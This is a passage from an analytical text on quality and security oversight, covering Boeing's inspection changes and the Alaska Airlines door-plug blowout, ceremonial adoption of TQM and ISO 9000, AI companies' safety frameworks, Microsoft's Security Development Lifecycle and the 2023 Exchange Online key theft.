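The FAA did not insist that inspectors belong to a separate department. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), one FAA official recalled telling Boeing "we don't care who inspects, we just want it inspected". He complained that the new checkers were less skilled than the old ones. The agency acknowledged that workers who inspect their own work appear to have a conflict of interest, but thought this could work with the right training and surveillance. Its case against Boeing was therefore mainly about competence and evidence, and only partly about independence.

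Boeing restored some inspections of precisely drilled holes in 2019 and 2020, and others after the 2021 ruling. IAM District 751, the machinists' union, reported that the company recalled many laid-off inspectors. By January 2024 Boeing had about 3,600 inspectors, 20% more than its peak before the pandemic. Elizabeth Lund, its senior vice president for quality, told accident investigators that Boeing had undone much of the program and had not properly looked at all the risks when it removed the inspections. Some self-inspection remained in 2024, in shops near Seattle and in Salt Lake City that made parts and assembled sections. Before giving any more inspections to production workers, Boeing's quality organization had to assess the risk and obtain a second approval.

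### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

The official investigation found a cause other than the inspector cuts, which many people linked to the accident. *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, describes what happened. In September 2023 workers at Boeing's plant in Renton, Washington, removed the four bolts holding the plug in place and opened it to repair rivets beside it. Nobody created the removal record that Boeing's rules required, which would have called for an inspection once the plug was closed. The next day, when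 none of the plant's door-plug specialists were on duty, somebody closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector checked it.

The NTSB's full report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), gives the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight. For at least ten years, workers had had trouble complying with the instruction on removing parts. Boeing had already restored many inspections by the time of the accident, so the accident is poor evidence of the harm done by removing them. It does show a weakness of separate inspection. Inspectors mostly use the production team's records to decide what to examine, so even a very independent inspector cannot judge a job that nobody has recorded.

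The FAA then spent six weeks auditing 737 production. Boeing failed 33 of the 89 aspects reviewed at Renton, Fortune (2024) reported. According to details obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, one mechanic measured a door gap with a one-inch piece of ruler that he kept in his wallet. He had done so for at least three years, and an inspector had seen him do it. Another worker could not reach a place he was supposed to measure, so he marked the job complete because somebody would check it at the final door inspection. Deming had warned about relying on other people's checks in this way, and hiring more inspectors would not fix it.

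The audit also doesn't support relying on the production line alone. In Boeing's survey of about 2,100 production staff that May, only 47% responded favorably to a statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. This supports the premise in the argument from independence that people responsible for the schedule tend to settle doubts in favor of continuing.

Boeing has since regained the authority to issue final airworthiness certificates, which the FAA had taken over for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of them, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. Over eight months the two sets of reviews produced comparable findings, and in July 2026 the FAA (2026) returned all of the certification work to a unit inside Boeing that is independent of the rest of the company and acts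 on the agency's behalf. Boeing's staff may have been more careful because they knew the agency was comparing results. Still, the FAA compared the new checker with the old one before it stepped back, and it continues to audit the factory, whereas Boeing had no such process when it removed its inspections.

### When a company can do without separate checkers

If nobody independent checks a product before release, customers find whatever faults the makers missed. The harm depends first on how easily the makers can contain and fix those faults. Small releases leave fewer changes to search for the cause, and rolling back quickly to the previous version limits how long a fault lasts. Harry's group came close to these conditions. It released new work at least every three weeks, to a few customers first, and could repair most mistakes quickly.

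Windows met these conditions only in part. Microsoft also released updates to a small share of users first, but a major update contained months of work, and withdrawing it did not restore deleted files. An aircraft meets none of the conditions. The 737 flew for about three months without the bolts for its door plug, while the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch, which a routine preflight inspection would not have revealed.

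That last detail suggests a further condition, that somebody notices the failure soon after release. Customers complain within minutes when a cloud service stops responding, but a service that silently damaged their stored code might go on doing so for weeks. The conditions therefore apply to kinds of failure more than to whole products. The same team could safely drop separate checks for broken buttons and keep them for anything that deletes data.

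The evidence for these conditions comes from one success, reported by its own manager, and two troubled cases with other possible explanations. The evidence is stronger on the order of events. Harry's group built its new tests and release methods as it gave up the old ones, and Boeing's wing mechanics had a proven tool before inspectors stopped checking every aircraft. Elsewhere, Boeing removed inspections before showing that anything could replace them, and later had to restore many of them.

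## Adopting a quality system in name only: TQM and ISO 9000

At Microsoft and Boeing, the people who built the product took over some of the checking. Many other companies announced a new quality system, wrote the manuals and displayed a certificate, while people on the line worked much as before. These cases are no evidence of whether production teams can take over specialist work, because the production teams in them never took it over.

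Most of the research on this problem concerns two systems, TQM and ISO 9000. ISO 9000 is a family of international standards for managing quality, first published in 1987. To earn a certificate, now issued under the standard ISO 9001, a company writes down its procedures, keeps records of following them and pays an outside body to audit it. The requirements cover how a company manages its work and set no minimum quality for what it sells. Many buyers order only from certified suppliers.

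### What makes adoption ceremonial

The classic account of the problem, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), predates ISO 9000 by ten years. The two sociologists distinguished an organization's formal structure (its departments, positions, programs and written policies) from the daily work of its people. They argued that organizations often create formal structure because courts, professions, governments and the public regard certain structures as the proper way to run things, rather than to coordinate complicated work, as the usual theory held. An organization with the approved structures gains trust and money and is more likely to survive, whether or not the structures help with the work.

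Approved structures follow general rules, so they often fit an organization's particular work badly. An organization could refuse the rules and lose support, or follow them rigidly and lose touch with the people it deals with. It could also admit that its structure does not suit the work, or promise to reform it, but either would concede that the present structure is unsound. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations usually avoid these options through "decoupling", their term for keeping structure and work apart. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, let inspection become a formality and avoid collecting figures on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. People inside and outside the organization then trust one another to be competent and overlook discrepancies.

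Ceremonial adoption is therefore taking on a practice's forms, such as documents and certificates, while daily work stays largely the same. It is easy to confuse with failed adoption, partial adoption and fraud. Suppose that a factory announces that workers on all ten of its lines will use Deming's control charts:

- **Ceremonial adoption:** Workers plot true measurements every shift and a clerk files the charts, but nobody does anything when a point falls outside the limits.
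- **Failed adoption:** Workers and managers use the charts in earnest for a year, cannot agree on what they are for, and give up.
- **Partial adoption:** Two lines use the charts properly and the other eight have none.
- **Fraud:** Workers invent the measurements.

Failed adoption seems to have been common. MIT Sloan Management Review's *TQM's Challenge to Management Theory and Practice* describes companies whose quality programs brought some tangible improvements, then lost momentum amid disagreements over goals and procedures, and collapsed. Everyone in such a company can see that the program has ended, whereas a ceremonial program looks complete, so nobody sets out to repair it. Nor does a ceremonial program require anyone to lie, since every chart in the factory's files may be accurate. However, a program can be both ceremonial and fraudulent. If the factory with charts on two lines tells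 customers that it uses them on every line, its program on the other eight is pure ceremony and arguably fraud.

### Hospitals that adopted TQM early and late

Meyer and Rowan offered a theory, illustrated mostly with schools and hospitals, and left others to test it. If the theory is right, organizations' reasons for adopting a practice should change as the practice spreads. The first adopters gain little prestige from a system few people have heard of, so they probably want it to improve their work. Once everybody expects a well-run organization to have the system, others may adopt it to avoid the embarrassment of going without.

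Westphal, Gulati and Shortell's *Customization Or Conformity?* (1997) tested this idea with survey answers and archival records from more than 2,700 US hospitals. Early adopters tailored TQM to their own needs to become more efficient, while later adopters took on its standard form and gained legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accepted them as properly run.

The study also examined hospitals' ties to one another through alliances and membership of the same hospital system. According to AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, a summary on a wiki about academic papers, the study predicted that late adopters with more partners that used TQM would keep closer to the standard form, while early adopters with more such partners would depart from it more. It also predicted that closer conformity would go with more legitimacy and less efficiency. The results supported this framework. A plausible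 reading is that early adopters asked their partners how to make TQM work, whereas late adopters asked what a TQM program was supposed to look like.

The sample is large, but a hospital that copied the standard version of TQM did not necessarily adopt it in name only. It may have used that version every day and had disappointing results because it suited the hospital badly. Late adopters may also have been less efficient from the start. A survey of thousands of hospitals can hardly establish whether nurses and clerks changed how they worked. Somebody had to spend time inside an organization to find that out.

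### How TQM lost its statistics

Zbaracki (1998), in *The rhetoric and reality of total quality management*, studied TQM in five organizations using interviews, documents and observation. He interviewed between 9 and 16 people in each. The organizations included businesses and government bodies and had little in common apart from TQM.

Zbaracki found that managers heard success stories about TQM, built their own programs on them, and then filtered their experience into another success story to tell others. Managers at the next company started from that story, and as the cycle repeated, talk about TQM became more optimistic than experience justified. Managers did not have to be dishonest, since someone invited to speak about her program at a conference is unlikely to talk about the part that went wrong.

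Meanwhile, the technical side of TQM struggled, especially its statistical methods. According to AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*, some people did not know what TQM was and others found the statistics intimidating. *Rhetoric vs. Reality*, Talking About Organizations' notes to a podcast about the study, recounts that in some of the organizations the gap between rhetoric and reality grew until workers had little idea what TQM was. Workers who hear slogans about quality but don't have control charts lack a rule for when to adjust a machine.

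A study of five organizations chosen for their differences can show how this drift happens, but not how often. The drift is consistent with Easton and Jarrell's finding that companies with more advanced TQM systems improved more than the rest.

### What employees and company records reveal about ISO 9000

Candid opinions of ISO 9000 are hard to collect because a company that depends commercially on its certificate has good reason to praise the system. Boiral's *ISO 9000* (2003) draws on interviews with almost 50 people, held away from their workplaces. Many were critical of the standard, and their support for it was often superficial. Boiral sorted them into "quality enthusiasts", "ceremonial integrators" and "dissidents". The enthusiasts often talked like the managers in Zbaracki's study, but the other two groups did not share their view. An auditor who interviews only the enthusiasts could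 therefore overestimate how well staff have accepted the system. Boiral compared certification to a rite of passage.

Certified companies nevertheless did well by some measures. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterward. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and payrolls grew faster, according to the paper's 2008 version.

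These results count against the view that certification is paperwork with no consequences, since more jobs and a bigger payroll are real changes for employees. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but companies already planning to grow may still have been more likely to seek a certificate.

It is less clear that certification changed how the companies worked. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that even companies that adopt a system only for show will survive longer, because approved structures attract customers and money. If a large manufacturer buys only from certified suppliers, a certificate will raise a supplier's sales even if its staff don't follow the certified procedures. Higher sales and longer survival could therefore come from either the certificate itself or better management. Counts of defects or customer complaints before and after certification would be more informative.

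### How a practice becomes ceremonial

Both outside pressure and circumstances inside a firm can lead it to adopt a quality system in name only. In the usual explanation, a customer or regulator demands a certificate, or competitors have one, and managers have to adopt a system whose requirements they may not understand. *Symbolic adoption of ISO 9000 in small and medium-sized enterprises*, based on 65 interviews with managers and employees at eight Spanish firms, instead attributes symbolic adoption to circumstances inside the firms.

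A company that adopts a quality system, whatever its reason, has to show that it has done so. Outsiders can see a manual, a job title or a training record, but not what a mechanic decides on a night shift. A company that is short of time will therefore produce the visible parts first.

An auditor then comes, often for only a few days, and checks that a procedure exists and that the records match it. In the factory with the control charts, she would notice a missing week of charts, but she would be less likely to notice that nobody had responded to a point outside the limits three months earlier, because the chart is complete. Boeing's inspectors also relied on records and had a similar weakness. Meyer and Rowan add that close evaluation would document an organization's inefficiency, so its managers have little reason to ask for it.

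Investigations disappear because they take much longer than record-keeping. Plotting a point on a chart takes a minute, while investigating one may stop a machine for an hour. When a delivery is late, a supervisor can skip the investigation and no auditor will object. He cannot safely skip the plotting, because the company could lose its certificate over a gap in the records. After enough late deliveries, the workers still fill in every chart but no longer read them.

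This sequence is pieced together from separate studies, none of which followed a single company through every stage. The last stage matters most for absorption. When specialists hand a technique to a production team, documents and checklists transfer much more easily than the willingness to stop work over an inconvenient result.

### Telling real adoption from ceremony

The most useful test is whether the practice has ever changed a decision, preferably one that was expensive to change. For control charts, it is even possible to calculate how often this should happen. If measurements from a stable process follow a bell curve, chance alone puts about 0.27% of them outside Shewhart's limits. A worker who plots 10 points a shift for 250 shifts plots 2,500 points a year:

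- The expected number of false alarms is 2,500 × 0.0027, or about 7.
- The probability of having none at all is 0.9973²⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.1%.

A year without alarms is therefore suspicious. The limits may be out of date because nobody has maintained them, or somebody may be inventing the measurements. If there were seven alarms in a year and nobody investigated any of them, that suggests the monitoring is done for show.

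Other tests are less precise. An outsider can ask the people who do the work to explain the practice and look for bad news in its records. They can also check whether the company has adapted the practice to its own work, as the early hospitals did, and whether activity drops off between audits.

Brian Harry's group at Microsoft, which replaced its old tests over more than two years, contrasts with the weakest TQM programs in Zbaracki's study.

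| Test | Harry's group | The weakest programs that Zbaracki studied |
|---|---|---|
| Did the practice change decisions? | Yes. The group switched off unreliable tests and engineers dealt with the bug reports. | Probably seldom, since workers cannot act on a practice they barely know. |
| Could the people doing the work explain it? | Yes. They wrote the tests. | Some had little idea what TQM was. |
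| Did it bring bad news to light? | Yes, including some faults in the product. | Managers passed on the successes and hid the failures. |
| Did the organization adapt it? | Yes. It sorted its tests into four layers. | Yes, but the statistical methods suffered. |

The answers for Harry's group rest on his own account. Both organizations adapted the practice, so adaptation alone proves little. The important question is whether they kept the part that catches problems. Harry's group ended up testing more often, whereas a TQM program without statistics has lost its means of distinguishing real problems from chance.

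### Safety frameworks and certificates at AI companies

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard for managing AI. Like ISO 9001, it covers the management system, and it requires a company to have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and audit itself. An auditor can confirm that the company assessed a model's risks without judging whether the assessment was right, so a certificate is weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

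There is reason to expect ceremony in AI safety frameworks. Meyer and Rowan thought it most likely where outsiders have trouble judging what an organization produces. They observed that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that a high school graduate is harder to discredit. A model's safety is more like the graduate's education, because a customer can quickly find out whether the model writes good code but can't easily find out how it would behave in a rare and dangerous situation. This is a reason to examine the frameworks closely, though it does not show that they are empty.

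The decision test is harder to apply to a framework than to a control chart, because nobody knows how often a test for dangerous capabilities should raise an alarm. If a company tests six models and reports that none crossed its threshold, the models may have been safe, but the tests may also have been too weak to detect a dangerous capability, or the staff may have settled every doubtful result in favor of release. If a test result led the company to delay a release or add a costly safeguard, that would be better evidence that the framework affects its decisions. The company could also check the test by running it on a model deliberately trained to have the dangerous capability, much as a factory can check its inspectors by slipping a known bad part into a batch.

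Defenders of published frameworks can reply that a written commitment is valuable even if the company made it for appearances, because others can hold the company to it. An engineer who objects to a release can cite the company's promise instead of only her own opinion. Journalists and regulators can compare the promise with what happened. Boeing's rule on recording removed parts gave the door-plug investigators a standard to compare the work with.

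The reply is sound if the commitment is specific enough to break, outsiders can find out that the company broke it, and the company cannot quietly rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. A promise to take "appropriate measures" fails the first two conditions. But a company that expects others to hold it to its words has a reason to choose vaguer ones, and vague goals are among the signs of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Even a specific rule may help too late, as Boeing's did when it helped investigators only after the panel had blown out.

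## Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle: embedding security while keeping a center

Early in 2002 Microsoft stopped developing Windows for two months so that its engineers could look for security flaws, an expensive decision that suggests the security work was more than a formality. Over the next three years the company made looking for flaws a routine part of its product teams' jobs.

### Why Microsoft stopped work on Windows

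Microsoft had first tried to leave the problem to specialists. The Secure Windows Initiative began with two or three people, who were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the security bugs. Steve Lipner, who took charge of the group in 2001, calls this "completely naive" in an Infosecurity Magazine interview, *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The group switched to training and advising product teams, but Howard found that it could not work with enough of them one at a time.

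In 2001 two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer), Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft's products and made some customers reconsider using its web server. That October the team building .NET, a set of tools for programmers, found security bugs so striking that it paused development, trained everybody and looked for more. Howard, who did much of the training, describes the pause in Microsoft's retrospective. Nobody could think of anything better, so Lipner's group proposed doing the same for Windows Server 2003, an operating system then in development.

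In January 2002, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates emailed all employees, telling them to prioritize fixing security problems over adding features. The next month, the company took more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training, according to an eWeek timeline. The Windows division spent February and March on a "security push", in which engineers reviewed and tested existing code instead of writing new features. The teams behind the database SQL Server, the mail server Exchange and the Office programs finished their own pushes by July. Bekker (2002) reported in *Exchange 2000 SP3 Posted* that the Exchange review took eight weeks and found insecure permissions and default settings as well as faulty code.

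Lipner remembers the Windows push as chaotic, with the trainers barely one step ahead of the developers. He thinks one of their biggest mistakes was trying to turn developers into penetration testers, who attack a product as an intruder would, because most developers are not good at it. A company that wants production teams to take over specialist work therefore has to choose techniques that ordinary engineers can use.

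In 2004 Lipner's group asked senior management to make the new practices permanent. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, agreed before the scheduled discussion time was up, and the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) became mandatory for most products on July 1.

### The lifecycle stage by stage

**Training.** Engineers on covered products took a security course every year, because even competent engineers fall behind as attacks change. Howard told Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, that the central team wrote and taught the courses and that Microsoft tracked attendance up to its vice presidents. The company later had more than 30,000 people in development roles, so a half-day course for all of them would take 15,000 working days, or about 60 years of one person's work. Lipner advised his eventual successor to add a requirement to the SDL only if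 it would be effective.

At the start of a project, the product team asked the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser reviewed the product team's plans, told the team which security milestones it had to meet, and warned its managers if it was falling behind. Lipner and Howard stress that advisers helped product teams solve problems themselves. This kept the central team small relative to the number of engineers it served.

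The product team did threat modeling during design. They listed what each component had to protect, how an attacker could reach it, how likely harm was, and what would prevent it. A mail program, for example, has to protect the user's address book, which an attacker could reach through an attachment. If the attachment is a program, it could read the address book and send itself to everyone in it, so the team might stop users from opening such files directly. Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered threat modeling the most valuable part of the SDL. Its benefits hardly appear in bug counts, because a good threat model keeps developers from creating the bug.

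Developers ran scanners on their own code and reviewed by hand what the scanners could not check. They also used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately malformed inputs to see whether it fails. A fuzzer for a photo viewer might take a valid picture file and set its width field to an impossible number. Somebody has to build or configure a fuzzer for each file format, so it can find errors that a general scanner misses.

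In the security push, the product's team reviewed and tested the code again once the product was functionally complete and customers were testing it. Microsoft put this stage late only because Windows Server 2003 happened to be at that point in early 2002. It kept the timing because a late push covers the finished version, including old code that nobody had touched during the project.

The central team carried out the Final Security Review two to six months before the software was finished. The product team filled in a questionnaire and sat for an interview. Reviewers then rechecked bugs that the product team had first classed as security problems and later dismissed, since a team short of time has a reason to dismiss them. They also checked whether flaws recently reported in similar software would affect the product, and for major releases they attacked it themselves. If they found many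 flaws, the proper response was to repeat the earlier stages, because fixing only those flaws would leave others of the same kind in place. The review of Windows Server 2003 significantly affected which features Microsoft left on by default.

After release, outsiders reported vulnerabilities to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Microsoft then fixed each flaw, searched the surrounding code for similar ones, and documented how the flaw had arisen and whether the SDL needed to change, Lipner told eWeek in 2005.

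The table breaks each stage into the four parts of a duty. Lipner and Howard did not use these categories, so some entries are inferences from the jobs they describe.

| Stage | Product team | Central team |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Accountability for attendance | Task of teaching; upkeep of the courses |
| Security adviser | Task of planning security work; accountability for the plan | Task of advising the team and warning its managers |
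| Threat modeling | Task; accountability; upkeep of each model | Upkeep of the method |
| Scanning and fuzzing | Task; accountability | Much of the upkeep |
| Security push | Task; accountability | Task of training and advising |
| Final Security Review | Accountability for fixing what reviewers found | Task of reviewing; a share of release authority |
| Response | Task of repairing the product | Task of finding the cause; upkeep of the SDL |

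The central team kept its firmest control over updating the requirements. Under Microsoft's published 2012 version of the process, new requirements came out every six months, with three months' notice so that product teams could plan. A product normally had to meet the requirements in force on the day it registered for review, but to ship, it also had to meet every requirement that was by then more than a year old. A team that registered in early 2012 and shipped in late 2013 therefore had to meet requirements introduced after it registered. The central team could also add a requirement at any time in response to a new threat.

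### Security bulletins before and after

Microsoft measured the results mainly by counting its security bulletins, the public notices that describe vulnerabilities and their fixes. Howard gave the following counts in a 2004 post for Microsoft. The SQL Server and Exchange figures compare each product before and after its Service Pack 3, the package of fixes that included the results of its security push.

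| Comparison | Before | After | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003, critical or important bulletins | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months on each side |
| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months on each side |

Lipner and Howard warned in 2005 that the samples were small, the periods were short, and it was too early for conclusive claims. But chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If each bulletin had been equally likely to fall before or after the service pack, there would be about a 1% chance that at least 13 of SQL Server's 16 came before it, and about a 3.5% chance that at least seven of Exchange's eight did. These figures assume that bulletins are independent. They are not, because a researcher who finds one flaw often finds others nearby.

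The size of the improvement is less certain. *Windows Server 2003 security questioned* (Rossi, 2004) reports that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, counted 28 bulletins for the older Windows and 15 for the newer one, a fall of 46% instead of 78%. Wilcox attributed the difference to a change in how Microsoft rated severity. Howard replied in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that the company had re-rated the old bulletins on the new scale. That might explain Microsoft's higher figure for the older product, but not why Wilcox found 15 bulletins for the newer one where Microsoft counted nine. Microsoft's figures for a longer period, about two and a half years after each release, also show a smaller improvement. They fell 41%, from 69 to 41, according to a New York Times report quoted in the blog post *Counting Vulnerabilities* (2005).

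Bulletins are an imperfect count of flaws. One bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities, and Microsoft fixed others in service packs without announcing them, as a security specialist named Cooper pointed out in Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). The count also depends on how hard outsiders look. Lipner said in 2005 that the SDL had driven researchers to look elsewhere, and he considered this a success. If fewer people were searching Microsoft's code, bulletins would have fallen further than the number of flaws did. SQL Server and Exchange had also been on sale for some time before their service packs, so outsiders may already have found the easiest flaws.

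A test that Lipner cites in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* avoids some of these problems. Dan Kaminsky, an outside researcher, fuzzed several versions of Office and found 126 exploitable vulnerabilities in Office 2003 but only seven potential ones in Office 2010. Because he tested both versions himself, a shift in other researchers' attention cannot explain the difference. Microsoft had been fuzzing its own products heavily by then, so the test probably made Office look more secure than a different kind of attack would have.

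There is fairly good evidence that Microsoft's software became more secure, but much weaker evidence that moving work to product teams was the cause, which is the second premise of the argument from precedent. In the same few years, Microsoft also paused development, bought better tools, trained thousands of people and enlarged its central team. Lipner and Howard called that team critical to the SDL's success, so their results are a precedent for embedding security work while keeping a strong central team, and provide little evidence about embedding it without one.

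### The center moves into the cloud division

By 2014 Microsoft was moving from boxed software to cloud services, which it runs itself and can change every day. Scott Charney, who led Trustworthy Computing, argued in his September post for Microsoft that security processes built for a three-year release cycle were no longer enough. Companies also faced attacks by governments, which can pursue one target for years. Charney wanted his group closer to the engineers who built the cloud, and wrote that he had designed the reorganization himself. The group kept the SDL and Operational Security Assurance, a similar company-wide program for running online services.

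The move coincided with the layoffs in which many of Microsoft's testers lost their jobs. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) reported that an undisclosed number of the 2,100 people laid off that week came from Trustworthy Computing, and described the group as effectively shut down. Christopher Budd, who had worked in the response center for about a decade, was more optimistic. He told Lemos (2014), in *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy*, that security staff inside a product group can influence a design from the beginning, while a separate group causes frustration by asking for changes later. He also said that most of Microsoft's improvements came before Trustworthy Computing became a separate group in 2008.

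Later reports suggest that the response process was under strain. Andrew Harris, a Microsoft employee, warned colleagues about a flaw in how customers signed in to its services, and left in August 2020 frustrated that the company had not fixed it. Within months, according to ProPublica, it emerged that Russian hackers had used the flaw to take data from US government agencies in the SolarWinds attack. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), the ProPublica reporter described the response center as understaffed and in conflict with product teams. A former employee had told her that staff learned to look for reasons not to fix reported flaws. A central team can therefore keep its formal role while losing the capacity to do its job.

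### The stolen signing key

In May 2023 a group that US investigators link to the Chinese government began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud mail service. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, published the fullest account. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

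When somebody signs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Other parts of the service check the signature and let the holder in. Anybody who has the key can therefore make a token in any user's name without knowing that user's password. The attackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016, and Microsoft has never established how they got it.

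Two further failures made the key so powerful. First, Microsoft had stopped replacing old consumer keys. Companies regularly replace, or "rotate", signing keys so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business customers but rotated consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so altogether after a manual rotation contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old, so the 2016 key still worked seven years later. Second, the key should have opened only consumer accounts, but some business services accepted it too. Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one place without adequately updating the software that told them apart.

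The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, through an alert its staff had written for a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then published a probable explanation of the theft, realized soon afterward that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, and did not correct it for more than six months.

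The key lasted so long because of poor upkeep, as with the unmaintained scanner at the hypothetical payment company, but the results were far worse. The decision to stop rotation also fits the argument from independence, specifically its premise about people who answer for the schedule, although here the competing goal was to keep a service running. Customers noticed the outage at once and complained, but the old key caused no trouble until somebody stole it.

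The board found Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It quoted Gates's 2002 email at length and concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". Its recommendations focused more on top management than on how the company was organized. It wanted the chief executive and directors to oversee security themselves, publish a plan with dates, and consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved.

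### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. After the board's report, it expanded the program and made part of its most senior executives' pay depend on progress in security. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative* reported in 2025 that every employee also had a security goal tied to performance reviews. The company appointed deputy chief information security officers to work with its engineering divisions under a central chief. This resembles Deming's plan, in which statisticians worked in a division but had technical ties to a central leader.

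Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. Microsoft called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* had already disputed an earlier version of that claim because Microsoft had not halted development of its main products, as it did in 2002. A halt visibly sacrifices features for security, whereas a count of engineers' time depends on what the company classes as security work.

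By July 2026, three of the program's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's fourth progress report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). Phishing-resistant sign-in methods covered 99.97% of the company's user-device combinations, and Microsoft had removed 1.4 million unused applications, according to its *Securing our future* (2026). Microsoft still used the deputy security chiefs and a central risk register to hold divisions accountable. It had also built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, network and settings together to find weaknesses that no single check would catch. Microsoft's security engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, so few were false alarms, but this figure does not measure how many weaknesses the system misses.

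Most of these figures measure how widely Microsoft has applied a protection. Coverage matters because the 2023 attackers succeeded through a part of the company where a known protection was missing. But it doesn't directly measure how often attackers get in or how much they take, which is what customers care about. For example, more than 99% of full-time employees completed the mandatory conduct training, but a company could achieve that without changing any engineering decisions.

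### Did embedding decay, or did the threat change?

One reading of these events is that embedded security work decays without a strong central team. The SDL improved Microsoft's software while a growing central team ran it. In 2014 the company shrank that team and moved it into a product division, and within ten years a government board found that security had lost its priority. The timing and the kind of failure both fit this reading, since the central team had mainly handled upkeep.

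The other interpretation is that the SDL kept working but the threats changed. It targeted flaws in software before release, and by that standard the products may well have kept improving. James Forshaw, a security researcher who has studied Windows for two decades, wrote in Microsoft's retrospective that exploitable bugs had become harder to find, but that there were more places to look for them. The 2023 attackers had a valid key, and a Final Security Review of boxed software would not have covered how recently keys had been replaced. Charney had warned in 2014 that the old processes would not be enough.

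The board's comparison with other cloud companies is strong evidence that the new threat does not excuse Microsoft. Investigators linked the same attackers to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than twenty other companies, in which they targeted sign-in systems, so Microsoft had about fourteen years to prepare for the same threat. Google responded to the campaign by rebuilding its sign-in system. It automated key rotation where it could and recorded as many of the tokens it issued as possible, so that it could reject a forged token even if the signature was valid. Amazon and Oracle had different designs that also limited what a thief could do with stolen credentials.

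Those fourteen years also weaken the first reading. Trustworthy Computing was a separate and well-supported group for about five of them, yet at the end of those five years Microsoft's already old consumer sign-in system still depended on manual key rotation. A strong center had not corrected the weakness either. The reorganization did not create the problem, though it may have made a later correction less likely.

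Telling the two explanations apart would require the rates of serious security failures at Microsoft before and after 2014, compared with the rates at companies that kept their central teams. A single intrusion, however damaging, can't show whether failures became more frequent. It would also help to know how many people Microsoft's central team lost and whether any of them had been responsible for the sign-in system.

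The most likely explanation combines the two. The threat shifted from flaws in products to the way Microsoft ran its services, and nobody with enough authority made sure that the security work shifted too. The center was formally responsible for this through Operational Security Assurance, but Microsoft did not rotate the consumer keys for two years. Neither the board nor Microsoft proposed returning the daily security work to a separate department. Engineers still do it, but Microsoft added pressure from senior management and specialists in each division who report to someone outside it.

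## What central security groups keep and what they lose

Microsoft's product teams took over most of the daily security work, but a central team kept writing the requirements and learning from new flaws. A retained function is work that specialists keep, for a lasting reason, after the routine work has moved to production teams. Scanning is a delayed transfer, not a retained function, if a security team still runs every scan only because nobody has installed the scanner in the developers' tools.

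Four reasons could keep a function central: economies of scale, rare expertise, independence, and attackers who move from one product to another. Economies of scale call for a shared team, but any shared engineering team could do the work. Expertise becomes less rare as developers learn and tools improve. Independence requires a team that is not responsible for the schedule. Because attackers move between products, somebody has to watch all the products at once, even if every developer becomes a security expert.

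### The largest survey of security programs

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a survey of what companies do to secure their software. Gary McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess created it in 2008, according to *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025). Black Duck, which sells software security tools and services, now runs it. The 16th and latest edition covers 111 organizations with 223,700 developers (Black Duck, 2026).

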